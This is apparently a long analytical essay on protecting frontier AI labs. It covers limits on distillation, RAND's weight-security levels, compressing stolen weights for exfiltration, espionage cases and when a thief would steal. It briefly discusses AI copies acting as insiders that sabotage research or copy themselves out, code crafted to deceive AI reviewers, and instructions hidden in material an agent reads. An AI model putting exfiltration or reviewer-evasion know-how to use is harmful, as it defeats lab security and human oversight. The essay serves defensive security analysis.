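OpenAI reports an even larger improvement from an internal test in which automated attackers adapted to the model's defences. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, OKDiario reports that the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These laboratory tests covered known kinds of attack, and real distillers may find others. Distillers are certainly still trying, since OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of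 accounts each week.

A company's defences can also send distillers to its competitors. The sources cited in IBTimes UK said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese labs towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser at the time. A rival needs answers from a model better than its own, not necessarily Claude, so it will use whichever strong model is easiest to distil. The total that distillers collect could therefore have fallen by much less than Anthropic's 99%.

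### Keeping the best model off the market

A simpler defence is for Larch not to sell the model. A rival can't train on the answers of a model that only Larch's staff can query. All the attacks Anthropic reported in September were on publicly available models. It had seen no attempts on its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. By contrast, the American agencies accuse Moonshot of extracting a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The lack of attempts on Mythos is weak evidence that withholding works, since outsiders had little opportunity to try and Anthropic may have missed some.

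Withholding its model costs Larch whatever customers would have paid for it, and protects only Larch's lead over the best model anyone else sells. If another company releases an equally capable model next month, rivals can distil that one. Withholding is therefore most useful to a developer that is clearly ahead.

Larch might instead sell the model and have it refuse to help strangers with AI research. That would be a weaker defence, because a student model can learn useful skills from harmless answers. OpenAI ran its experiment because it worried that ordinary coding and defensive-security answers might teach a student to attack computers. Similarly, a student trained on many good answers about ordinary software would probably get better at writing the code for experiments.

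A rival can also copy some of the internal model's abilities indirectly, through the company's products. Suppose Larch distils its best model into a smaller one and sells that. A rival that then distils the smaller model gets some of the larger one's skill. To prevent this, Larch would have to train its products without the internal model's answers, which would make the products worse.

Even so, Larch has good reason to withhold an automated researcher. The model would speed up Larch's own research more than an ordinary product would, so Larch gives up less by keeping it internal. A rival could still hire Larch's staff or steal its insights and try to build something similar, but it would have to take the weights to get the model itself.

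The better this defence works, the more a rival gains by stealing the weights. In the earlier example, a rival with a research multiplier of 2 gained six extra months of progress by using a stolen model with a multiplier of 3 for half a year. If Larch sold that model and the rival distilled a student with a multiplier of 2.5 from it, the same theft would gain the rival only three months, so blocking distillation would double the gain from theft.

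## Can model weights be kept safe, and at what cost?

If Larch keeps its automated researcher off the market, a rival that wants the model has to get past Larch's security. How hard that is depends partly on the rival, because defences that stop a criminal gang may barely slow an intelligence agency. It also depends on how much inconvenience Larch will accept, since the measures that work best against states also hinder research.

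### Five classes of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop most attempts by the matching class. The names WSL1 to WSL5 distinguish these levels from the ones for algorithmic insights.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
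|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | WSL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | WSL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | About 10 people, several months | Up to $1 million | WSL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state, standard operation | About 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | WSL4 |
| OC5 | Leading state, top-priority operation | About 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | WSL5 |

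The same state can run both OC4 and OC5 operations, the top two classes. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. The budgets also overstate what an attack costs a state, because a state that has already found a secret flaw in widely used software can exploit it against Larch for much less than it cost to find.

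RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They largely agreed about WSL1 and WSL2, and disagreed more at each level above. Some thought the measures in WSL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says a WSL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, but says only that someone could plausibly claim a WSL5 system would stop most of the top-priority ones.

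### What the higher levels require

At WSL3, Larch must assume that an attacker may be an employee. It keeps the weights on a few dedicated machines, and staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. Larch also monitors staff for signs of trouble, sets traps for intruders, and pays an outside team with inside knowledge of its systems to attack them. Some experts told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people allowed to access them falls to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

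At WSL4, Larch stops trusting ordinary software and hardware at the most important points. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Larch also adopts confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, so that someone who controls the rest of the server can't read them. RAND's experts strongly agreed that confidential computing was the most promising next step, though it was not ready for large-scale use in 2024. Larch also vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' honesty, and lets the security team refuse to compromise when other departments object.

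WSL5 cuts the weights off from the outside world, except for models that customers are using. Nobody enters the room unsupervised, and all important software and hardware come from Larch itself or an extremely reliable supplier. If a critical system breaks, engineers can't plug in an outside device to find the fault, even if customers are waiting.

The number of independent layers of security also rises, from two at WSL3 to four at WSL4 and eight at WSL5. If each layer had an even chance of stopping an attacker, two layers would let through one attempt in four, and eight would let through one in 256. This calculation holds only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off several layers, those layers count as one. And none of the layers protects a copy of the weights that a researcher has left on a less secure server.

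### How size helps the defender

A weights file is large, and Larch can limit how fast data leaves. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If the only link out carries at most 10 megabits per second, moving the whole file takes

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁷ = 1.6 million seconds,

which is about 18.5 days. That gives Larch time to notice the theft. If Larch has a 10% chance of detecting it on any given day, the chance of catching the thief before the last of the file leaves is 1 − 0.9^18.5, or 86%.

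A thief can improve these odds by shrinking the file. Developers usually compress models by no more than a factor of four because they want the compressed version to run well immediately. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that a thief can compress a model much further and repair the damage afterwards with more training. They compressed a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 1.15 bits per parameter. After the repair, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

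The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. If 16-fold compression worked on Larch's model, the thief would need about 28 hours to copy the file out, and Larch's chance of catching the thief would fall from 86% to 11%. To make the theft take 18.5 days again, Larch would have to lower its limit to about 0.6 megabits per second.

The evidence for large models is much weaker. When Brown and colleagues compressed a 7-billion-parameter model to about 1.5 bits per parameter, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though they gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. They judged a 70-billion-parameter model only by how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, without testing whether it still worked. As with distillation, a small loss on a benchmark could mean a much worse researcher. A cautious defender can sensibly assume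 28 hours, but nobody has shown that a thief could compress a leading model this way and still have a good researcher.

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of changing the weights to protect them. Extra training made a model harder to compress, but only by 3 to 10%. Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers could undo this for one layer with little compute, but recovering a whole model was much harder.

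The third defence, a forensic watermark, hides a short code in the weights that records when and where that copy was in use. Adding it to a layer takes a tenth of a second, and it survived ordinary further training. The tests did not cover deliberate removal by a thief. A watermark can help Larch find out where a leak happened if the model turns up, but not if a rival only uses it privately.

Upload limits therefore look more useful than changes to the weights. Brown and colleagues call them one of the most straightforward and effective defences, and suggest generating images and video on separate machines so that the machines holding the main model need to send out only text. By their estimates, a customer who also uses voice and video receives nearly 40,000 times as much data a day as one who uses only text. Some of RAND's experts thought upload limits extremely useful and cheap, while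 others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

Larch can also check what passes through the link. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who controls the server running the model and tries to send the weights out through the model's answers. The size of the weights helps the defender, who also knows what normal output looks like because the model handles little besides text, but the enormous number of legitimate requests helps the attacker. This approach covers only theft through the model's answers, so Larch would still need guards to stop someone from carrying a machine away.

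### What developers have promised

Developers have mostly not committed publicly to protecting weights against the most capable states. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a security standard called ASL-3. The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target Anthropic. This makes it roughly equivalent to WSL3. Anthropic also began to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights, a useful measure because the weights are so large.

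Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing model weights, criticised other companies in a 2025 essay for IFP, a US think tank. Google DeepMind planned only WSL2, which does not protect against insiders or crime syndicates, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He wrote that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. DeepMind's framework was stricter about AI research than about weapons, and in 2025 it recommended level 3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research and level 4 for one that could automate it.

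A company's actual security may be better or worse than its framework promises. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading developers were finishing WSL2 and moving towards WSL3, that a few might have started on parts of WSL4, and that some were much further behind. She co-leads a group that works with these companies on security, so she is better informed than most outsiders, but she stressed that the estimate was her own. If she was right, a leading state that made a serious attempt in 2025 would have had a good chance of stealing most developers' weights.

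The EU's AI Act also obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't define "adequate". Under a voluntary code of practice that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, each company names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. It must also consider any others it expects, which leaves room for argument about foreign intelligence services. The code exempts a model once somebody publishes the weights of a more capable one. That could happen within months of the model's release, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones.

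### Building for WSL5

In 2024 RAND thought WSL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that a developer or government could immediately build a WSL5 site with proven technology, if the site only ran finished models. The site would have fixed software and few outside connections, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would suit an automated researcher poorly, because much of the researcher's work is writing new code.

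Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, is trying to make WSL5 work for research too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, lists a company close to fully automating AI research as a primary use case. In its design, the company's network has no connection to the internet. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", separate groups of machines on that network that run only code Larch has tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, even if every other defence fails. The copies test their ideas in confined environments on the same network, away from the weights.

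These rules would change how staff work. The buildings have no windows unless safety codes require them, and nobody may bring in a wireless device or work there alone. Researchers can't try out code interactively inside an enclave. Each enclave has to fit in one building. If Larch needs to move more data between enclaves than the limit allows, somebody has to carry it on an encrypted storage device. The draft concedes that this might make it impossible to spread one training run across several sites.

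Some of the equipment doesn't exist yet either. Thiergart and colleagues write that the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on another processor in the server, and that manufacturers of commercial chips don't claim their chips can withstand physical attacks. Changing a chip's design takes years, so developers have to ask for stronger protections well before they need them. The draft also doesn't settle whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough or whether vetting requires the government.

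The group wants developers to be able to reach WSL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed. A workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included talks on the draft and on a RAND standard for WSL3. But if OpenAI meets its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, that system could exist before the security designed for it is ready.

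### Guarding fifty thousand copies

An automated researcher is harder to protect than a model that answers a few questions for government officials, because Larch wants to run so many copies. Suppose Larch runs its trillion-parameter model on 10,000 chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each, and half of each chip's memory holds weights. One complete set of weights then needs about 29 chips, so the data centre contains about 350 sets. RAND recommends keeping copies of the weights in as few places as possible. Larch can limit stored copies to a handful, but it must load the weights onto thousands of chips, so it needs confidential computing that works across all of them.

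If 50,000 copies each write 50 tokens per second, at about four characters per token, they produce 80 megabits of text per second, eight times the limit in the earlier example. If Larch raised the limit to allow this, a thief could take the full weights in 2.3 days, or a version compressed 16-fold in three and a half hours.

Larch can also compress its own traffic. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced a model's answers to about 3% of their original size in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a study with two co-authors from Anthropic. They had the model rewrite its answers more concisely, then encoded the result using a language model's predictions, since text that a model can easily predict takes fewer bits to store. At that rate, the copies would need only 2.4 megabits per second, and stealing the compressed weights through such a link would take nearly five days.

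Rinberg and colleagues also had a small model ask a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about a problem and then revise its answer, so only ten bits had to cross the link. On school mathematics problems that only stronger models had solved at first, the small model corrected 23% of its wrong answers. But it corrected 19% when it answered the questions itself, and on a set of competition problems it did better that way. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the small model questioning and revising its own work, so ten bits may carry very little of the stronger model's ability.

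A more practical approach is to keep most of the text inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before its answers leave. Larch could also send out only a plan for each experiment and have weaker models outside carry it out. That would greatly reduce traffic, but Larch would lose some of the benefit of having its best model write the code.

Larch can keep experiments separate from the weights as long as the experiments don't need them. A copy testing a new way of cleaning data can train a small model outside the enclave. But a copy needs the weights to train Larch's best model further or to study how it works internally. Larch then has to test and sign the copy's code before running it inside. If each of 50,000 copies submitted one program a day and a person could check 20 a day, Larch would need 2,500 reviewers. It could use other copies as reviewers,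 but Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker can design code to deceive an AI reviewer.

The copies might be a threat themselves. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself outside the company as a new kind of insider, though their draft doesn't yet include measures specific to it. Companies often guard against human insiders by requiring two people to approve anything sensitive, because an attacker would find it harder to recruit two people than one. Two copies of the same model give much less protection, since a trick that works on one will probably work on the other. Larch would need a different model or a person as the second approver.

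### Who pays for the slowdown

The main drawback of security is that it slows AI companies down. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that this leads each company to spend too little on security. A 10% slowdown could hurt a company competing with others. But the country would gain if every company accepted the slowdown, because American AI progress at 90% speed is better than full-speed progress that China immediately steals.

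The earlier example of a research race gives a rough idea of when slowing down for security is worthwhile. If Larch is the leader and makes 18 months of ordinary progress in half a year, a 10% slowdown loses it 1.8 months of that progress, while a theft gives a foreign rival six months. If only the gap between them matters, the slowdown is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of theft by more than 30 percentage points (1.8 ÷ 6). If security halved Larch's speed, Larch would lose nine months, more than the rival would gain from the theft, so no reduction in risk could justify the slowdown.

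Larch would see this differently. It may not lose any customers because of the foreign rival's extra six months, but losing 1.8 months could let an American competitor overtake it. Nevo makes a similar point in his essay for IFP, noting for example that if a foreign state hides a backdoor in a company's model to use in a war, the company's peacetime profits stay the same. He also estimates that full-scale WSL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he wants the government to own them.

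Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts what would most improve AI security. Many of the highest-ranked ideas, including cost-sharing partnerships with the government, were beyond what a single company could carry out or would pay for. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof device for holding weights ranked eighth. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations.

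### Brundage's case against despair

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage uses "security doomer" for anyone who thinks that AI companies can't protect their systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He calls this a reasonable view. Attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once. The Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around a billion dollars, so states will spend that much on a target they care about. Employees of AI companies also complain about even minor security measures, such as having to use a separate work phone.

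Brundage also accepts that some traditional security methods would destroy the AI companies they are meant to protect. American AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers, so they can't require everyone to have a US security clearance. A company would not survive the competition if these methods slowed its research by half or annoyed its researchers into leaving for a rival.

He suggests protecting fewer things, because most algorithmic secrets are so easy to pass on that he expects guarding them would cost too much. Weights are easier to protect because they are enormous and almost nobody needs direct access to them, including most of the staff who work with the model. A company can therefore let people and software use a model freely while making its weights very hard to steal. It could also reserve the strictest measures for the few models that justify them.

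He compares weights to nuclear weapons, which states have mostly kept from thieves while having them ready for use, and to the secret keys that secure communication on the internet. A thief could do billions of dollars of damage with some of these keys, but companies routinely protect them while billions of people rely on them. An automated researcher's weights are harder to protect, because a key is a short number that a company can lock inside one small device, while Larch has to load its weights onto thousands of chips and let the model write code all day.

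Brundage considers the objection that weights aren't worth protecting if rivals can train good models cheaply or distil them. He replies that some weights will always cost far more or do something more sensitive than whatever rivals have. An automated researcher that Larch never sells is one example. He hopes to make stealing a model much more expensive than building an equivalent one, which doesn't require perfect security. He thinks companies and governments can lower the cost of security by sharing research and designs, especially for confidential computing.

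His plan leaves the algorithmic secrets mostly exposed. He argues that they matter only because they help someone with enough chips to produce or use better weights. But Larch has most reason to fear a rival with plenty of chips, which could use Larch's techniques to train its own automated researcher without stealing Larch's weights.

### Could better security make a race worse?

Peter Jordan argues that better security could strengthen the incentive to race. If Larch expects a rival to steal whatever it builds, being first is worth less. If a lead is worth *V* to Larch and a rival will erase it by theft with probability *q*, the lead is worth (1 − *q*) × *V* on average. Cutting *q* from 80% to 20% through better security makes the lead four times as valuable, which gives Larch more reason to cut corners to get it. A rival that can no longer count on stealing the model also has more reason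 to hurry.

Aschenbrenner thinks a secure lead would make the race less dangerous, because a country a year ahead can use some of that time to make its models safe. This reply to Jordan's argument is weaker if two developers are close together, because neither then has time to spare, however good its security is.

Weak security also leaves developers open to sabotage. Thiergart expects rivals to have much more reason to sabotage each other as AI research becomes automated, because a developer that loses a few weeks at the wrong moment may never catch up. Many of the measures that stop a thief from copying weights also make the weights harder to damage. A developer that could detect and block sabotage would have less reason to rush or retaliate.

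Security also can't make a lead permanent. In the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) argues that once one developer demonstrates a new capability, others can usually reproduce it more cheaply as chips improve and knowledge spreads. That makes winning a race less valuable than it might seem from Jordan's argument. It also limits how much speed Larch should give up for security, because the protection is worth only what Larch can achieve before its rivals build their own automated researcher.

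## How would espionage priorities change?

A foreign intelligence service that wants to catch up with Larch could start by recruiting a researcher, recording a meeting or reading the company's messages, rather than by stealing the weights, which Larch guards most closely. Most of the known cases look more like this than like weight theft. News reports through November 2026 describe no confirmed theft of a leading closed-weight model. That is weak evidence that nobody has stolen one, since copying the weights leaves the original file in place and a thief has good reason to keep quiet.

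A company might not notice that its model weights had been stolen. At a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) wrote up in January, participants said that many AI companies still had security closer to that of a start-up or a university. They thought this left the companies open to hackers, insiders and undetected break-ins.

### What intruders have taken so far

The best-documented theft is by an insider, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While at Google, he negotiated to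 become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Prosecutors said Ding had an intern use his Google ID card to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Google didn't detect unauthorised uploads until December 2023, according to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site. By then Ding had held most of the files for at least seven months.

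In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts because the evidence for this was insufficient, but he let the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

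After that ruling, the case is poor evidence of what the Chinese state wants. It does show that one engineer thought investors would pay for knowledge of how to build the machines, even without a model. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". An organised effort could presumably collect a lot more than the two thousand pages taken in this one.

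In April 2026 a small group from a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had restricted the model to a few dozen organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws. The group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). It used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and guessed where to find the model from details that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Fortune (2026) reported that the group still had access when the story broke later that month.

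Anthropic said it had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. The group could ask the model questions and save the answers, but there is no evidence that it had the weights. Anthropic could stop this kind of use by closing an account, but it couldn't switch off a stolen copy.

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, reached some of Anthropic's internal conversations while looking for flaws under an Anthropic programme that pays people for reporting them. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers failed for a few days before its AI agents found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, information on salaries and job offers, and workplace messages on Slack. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post report, says the messages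 included discussions of Anthropic's leading models.

Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached any source code or weights, and that it had detected some of the activity through its own monitoring before Cathedral reported it. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security consequences. Mowshowitz still called this the scariest of the recent hacks, because OpenAI and Anthropic both work mainly on Slack. A spy service could look for insights in the messages and use the salary data to decide whom to approach.

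An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that such everyday messages, calendars and shared files are usually a richer source than a heavily guarded laboratory, because they reveal who makes the decisions and which project is running late. Its writers are building a secure communications business, so they stand to gain from this conclusion, but Cathedral's results support it.

In October, US authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on suspicion of hiding a recording device inside a television in an executive conference room. ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office* reports that nobody has established whether the device recorded anything. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that he took weights, source code or customer data. RAND's study of insights had listed the alleged method.

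The closest case to a theft of weights was at Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for other companies. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports that in early October intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts, and in some cases reached datasets and "partially created" models. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* reports that after a second breach that month, Fireworks said it believed the attackers wanted money and may have planned to resell access to models. Neither report involves the weights of a leading closed model.

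Some tooling has leaked without a break-in. Ghaffary and Anderson report in *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code* that Anthropic mistakenly included internal source code in a release of its coding assistant.

### Which targets matter most at each stage

These intruders took what they could reach. A well-organised spy service's priorities at Larch would depend on how much of the research AI does. The ranking below is analysis, not a finding from any study. It assumes a state with tens of thousands of chips and good engineers, and 1 marks the target most worth pursuing next. The targets overlap because recruiting someone is also a way to get the others.

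| Target | AI assists people | AI does most research, people supervise | AI does research unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Recruiting a researcher | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Recruiting an insider with access | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tooling and logs | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Weights | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Secret use of Larch's machines | 6 | 6 | 4 |

While AI only assists human researchers, spies would prioritize research insights over model weights, because a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Stolen weights add much less. If the stolen model doubles the speed of research, and the thief can already reach 1.7 times normal speed with models that anyone can rent or download, using the stolen model for six months adds less than two months of progress.

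A researcher ranks second at this stage. She can tell the thief which ideas worked and answer questions when the thief's engineers get stuck. If she stays at Larch, she keeps learning about new techniques. An insider who has access but doesn't do research can copy documents in bulk, though he may not know which ones matter. The logs are less useful while people still settle many decisions in conversation. Secretly using Larch's machines ranks last because a state can rent similar models with far less risk.

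Now suppose agents do most of the research. The multiplier of Larch's unreleased model has risen to 5, while public models give the thief 2. Six months with the stolen weights would give the thief an extra 18 months of progress, so the weights rise from fifth to second among the thief's targets. The insider with access becomes the top target because he may be the only practical way past Larch's upload limits and might also be able to reach the logs.

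The logs rise to third because the thief would need to learn how to direct its stolen copies, and the logs contain the directors' instructions as well as the agents' results. Insights are less worth pursuing separately, since the logs would include many of them and a hidden microphone would pick up less if agents did most of the work. Researchers fall to fifth because, although any of Larch's 50 directors might have rare judgement, Larch can watch 50 people much more closely than 1,000.

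This order depends on the thief having enough compute for experiments. To a thief that doesn't, an insight that prevents nine failed experiments could be worth more than another thousand copies of an AI researcher. That thief should probably keep insights as its top target until AI works unaided, and perhaps after that.

Once AI does the research unaided, the weights are the top target because the thief no longer needs anyone to direct the copies. The insider drops to second, mainly because Larch could let agents do much of the work of running its machines, and an attacker might find it easier to trick an agent than to bribe one of the few people left. The logs stay third because they hold what the agents have learned since training, though stolen copies could rediscover many of those insights themselves. The researcher comes last because she may no longer understand how the agents built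 Larch's newest model.

Secret use also rises in priority at this stage, for a similar reason. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes criminals who already search the internet for unprotected models and use them to plan break-ins, while the owners pay for the computing power. An intruder who secretly controlled 1% of Larch's 10,000 chips could run about 500 copies of its researcher. He wouldn't have to get the weights past the upload limit, only the results, and a valuable result might fit on a page.

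If the copies needed supervision, the intruder would have to keep sending them instructions, and each message would give Larch another chance to notice. If they could work unaided, he could give them a goal and return a week later. But Larch could still end the operation by finding the unauthorized jobs, so a state with plenty of chips would do better to steal the weights. For a state with few chips, secretly running copies on Larch's computers might rank second at this stage, since it would provide both the copies and somewhere to run them.

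METR reports that AI still speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, so the first column best fits the end of 2026. The second column may fit soon, since by Anthropic's own count Claude already led a quarter of the company's research and development in August.

### The theft in AI 2027

In the scenario AI 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2 in early 2027, at about the second stage. Agent-2 is the most advanced model of OpenBrain, a fictional name for the leading American company. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, sets out the assumptions behind the theft.

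Dean expected the leading American start-ups to stay at WSL2 until 2026, because about 1,000 employees at each could work with the weights and this broad access was useful. Once their models began to speed up AI research enough to make a lead over China valuable, the companies would move to WSL3, mainly by restricting fast connections out of their data centres. Moving from WSL3 to WSL5 would take about 12 months, even as a top government priority. In this scenario, China steals the model during that period, when it is already worth stealing but the strongest protections aren't ready.

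In the forecast, the US government finds out within a month and helps OpenBrain tighten its security. China also protects its project because it fears American sabotage, and it reaches WSL5 a few months before the United States.

A company reaches one of Dean's levels only if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing the weights within two months. He based his estimates partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, where respondents largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. Workshop attendees may be more worried about theft than other specialists.

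Dean thought insights would be even harder to protect than weights. A company reaches his security levels for secrets only if a thief can't get 1 kilobyte, about half a page of plain text, of the most important 10 kilobytes it produced in the past month. He said that stealing this takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing 2 terabytes of weights, but his own figures give a ratio of two billion. He thought an amateur might manage the theft by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000.

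If insights were so easy to steal, China could have been stealing them all along, yet in the forecast it stays about six months behind until it steals the weights. Perhaps it had too few chips to use the insights fully, or perhaps it was already stealing them and would otherwise have been further behind. The forecast doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters because a thief limited mainly by chips would also gain less from stealing the weights.

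Some of Dean's forecast looks accurate at the end of 2026. He named Slack as a route to a company's secrets, and Cathedral got into Anthropic's Slack 18 months later. His date for WSL3 was also reasonable, though Anthropic adopted a roughly equivalent standard in May 2025, earlier than he expected. He was probably wrong that China would start to merge its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot were still developing separate models that autumn, with little public sign of a merger. He predicted the theft for early 2027, so nobody can yet say whether he was right.

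### The scientist and the systems administrator

If model weights become the target, spy services would have more reason to recruit people who can reach the machines that hold them, such as systems administrators. A recruited scientist has to understand the work well enough to pick out what matters and explain it, and she may go on reporting for years. A systems administrator can copy the weights even if he knows nothing about training models, and after one successful theft the spy service may not need him again.

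This makes more people worth recruiting. The forum member whose credentials gave access to Mythos worked for a contractor, and Ding was a software engineer rather than a famous researcher. Companies watch their star researchers closely because competitors want to hire them, but an attacker may prefer a supplier's employee whom no competitor has tried to poach.

Dean estimated how many employees with privileged access to an American company's insights were leaking them to the other side. He started from 0.5%, roughly the rate of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project, and raised it to 1% for 2026. With about 2,000 such employees, that would be 20 leakers. He expected automation to let companies cut the 2,000 to 200 in 2027, and then to about 100.

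If each person independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of *n* people is compromised is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is 87% for 200 people, 63% for 100, and 26% for 30, which is about the number that some of RAND's experts would give access to the weights. But a state that knew who the 30 were would concentrate its spying on them, so the real chance could be much higher.

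Larch may respond by giving more of the administrator's work to agents, which have no debts or relatives abroad for a spy to exploit. But an agent with broad access is itself a target. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave one instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code so it could review a company risk report. An attacker who hid instructions in something this instance read might have gained an insider's access without recruiting anyone, though no such attack has been reported.

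### Comparing the costs

Recruiting an insider can cost far less than hiring a top researcher. The Cipher Brief reports that a Chinese start-up offered Ding about $14,800 a month, plus bonuses and stock, to become its chief technology officer. That salary, roughly $178,000 a year, is a small fraction of the $100 million that Meta reportedly offered some researchers. It is only a rough guide to what an insider would cost, because it was pay for a job and not a bribe from a spy service.

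For $100 million, a state could pay for ten OC4 operations at the top of RAND's range, or a tenth of an OC5 operation. If each OC4 operation had an independent 20% chance of getting the weights, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of the ten succeeded. A failed attempt would probably lead Larch to improve its defences, which would lower the chances of later ones. Even so, if Larch were only at WSL3, a state would have good reason to prefer a few such operations to one very expensive recruit, who might know a twentieth of Larch's insights.

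Stealing the weights becomes less attractive as Larch's security improves. At WSL4, most OC4 operations would fail, so the state would need an OC5 operation, which would cost up to ten times as much as the pay offer and take some of its best people off other work for years. Recruiting a researcher for what she knows would then look more attractive again. So if Larch protected its weights very well but its insights poorly, a spy service might go back to targeting its researchers, even after AI had taken over most of the research.

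### Choosing when to steal

An intruder in Larch's network has to decide when to steal the weights. If nobody notices the first theft, he may be able to come back for the next model, but a state should plan as if it had only one chance.

The thief could get a better model by waiting, but each month Larch might find the intruder, replace the software he depends on or dismiss his insider. Suppose the thief has a multiplier of 2 from public models and would use the stolen model for six months. Larch's multiplier is 2.5 now, and the thief expects it to reach 3 in three months and 5 in nine months.

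| When the thief takes the weights | Gain if it succeeds | Average gain with a 10% monthly risk of losing access | Average gain with a 25% monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
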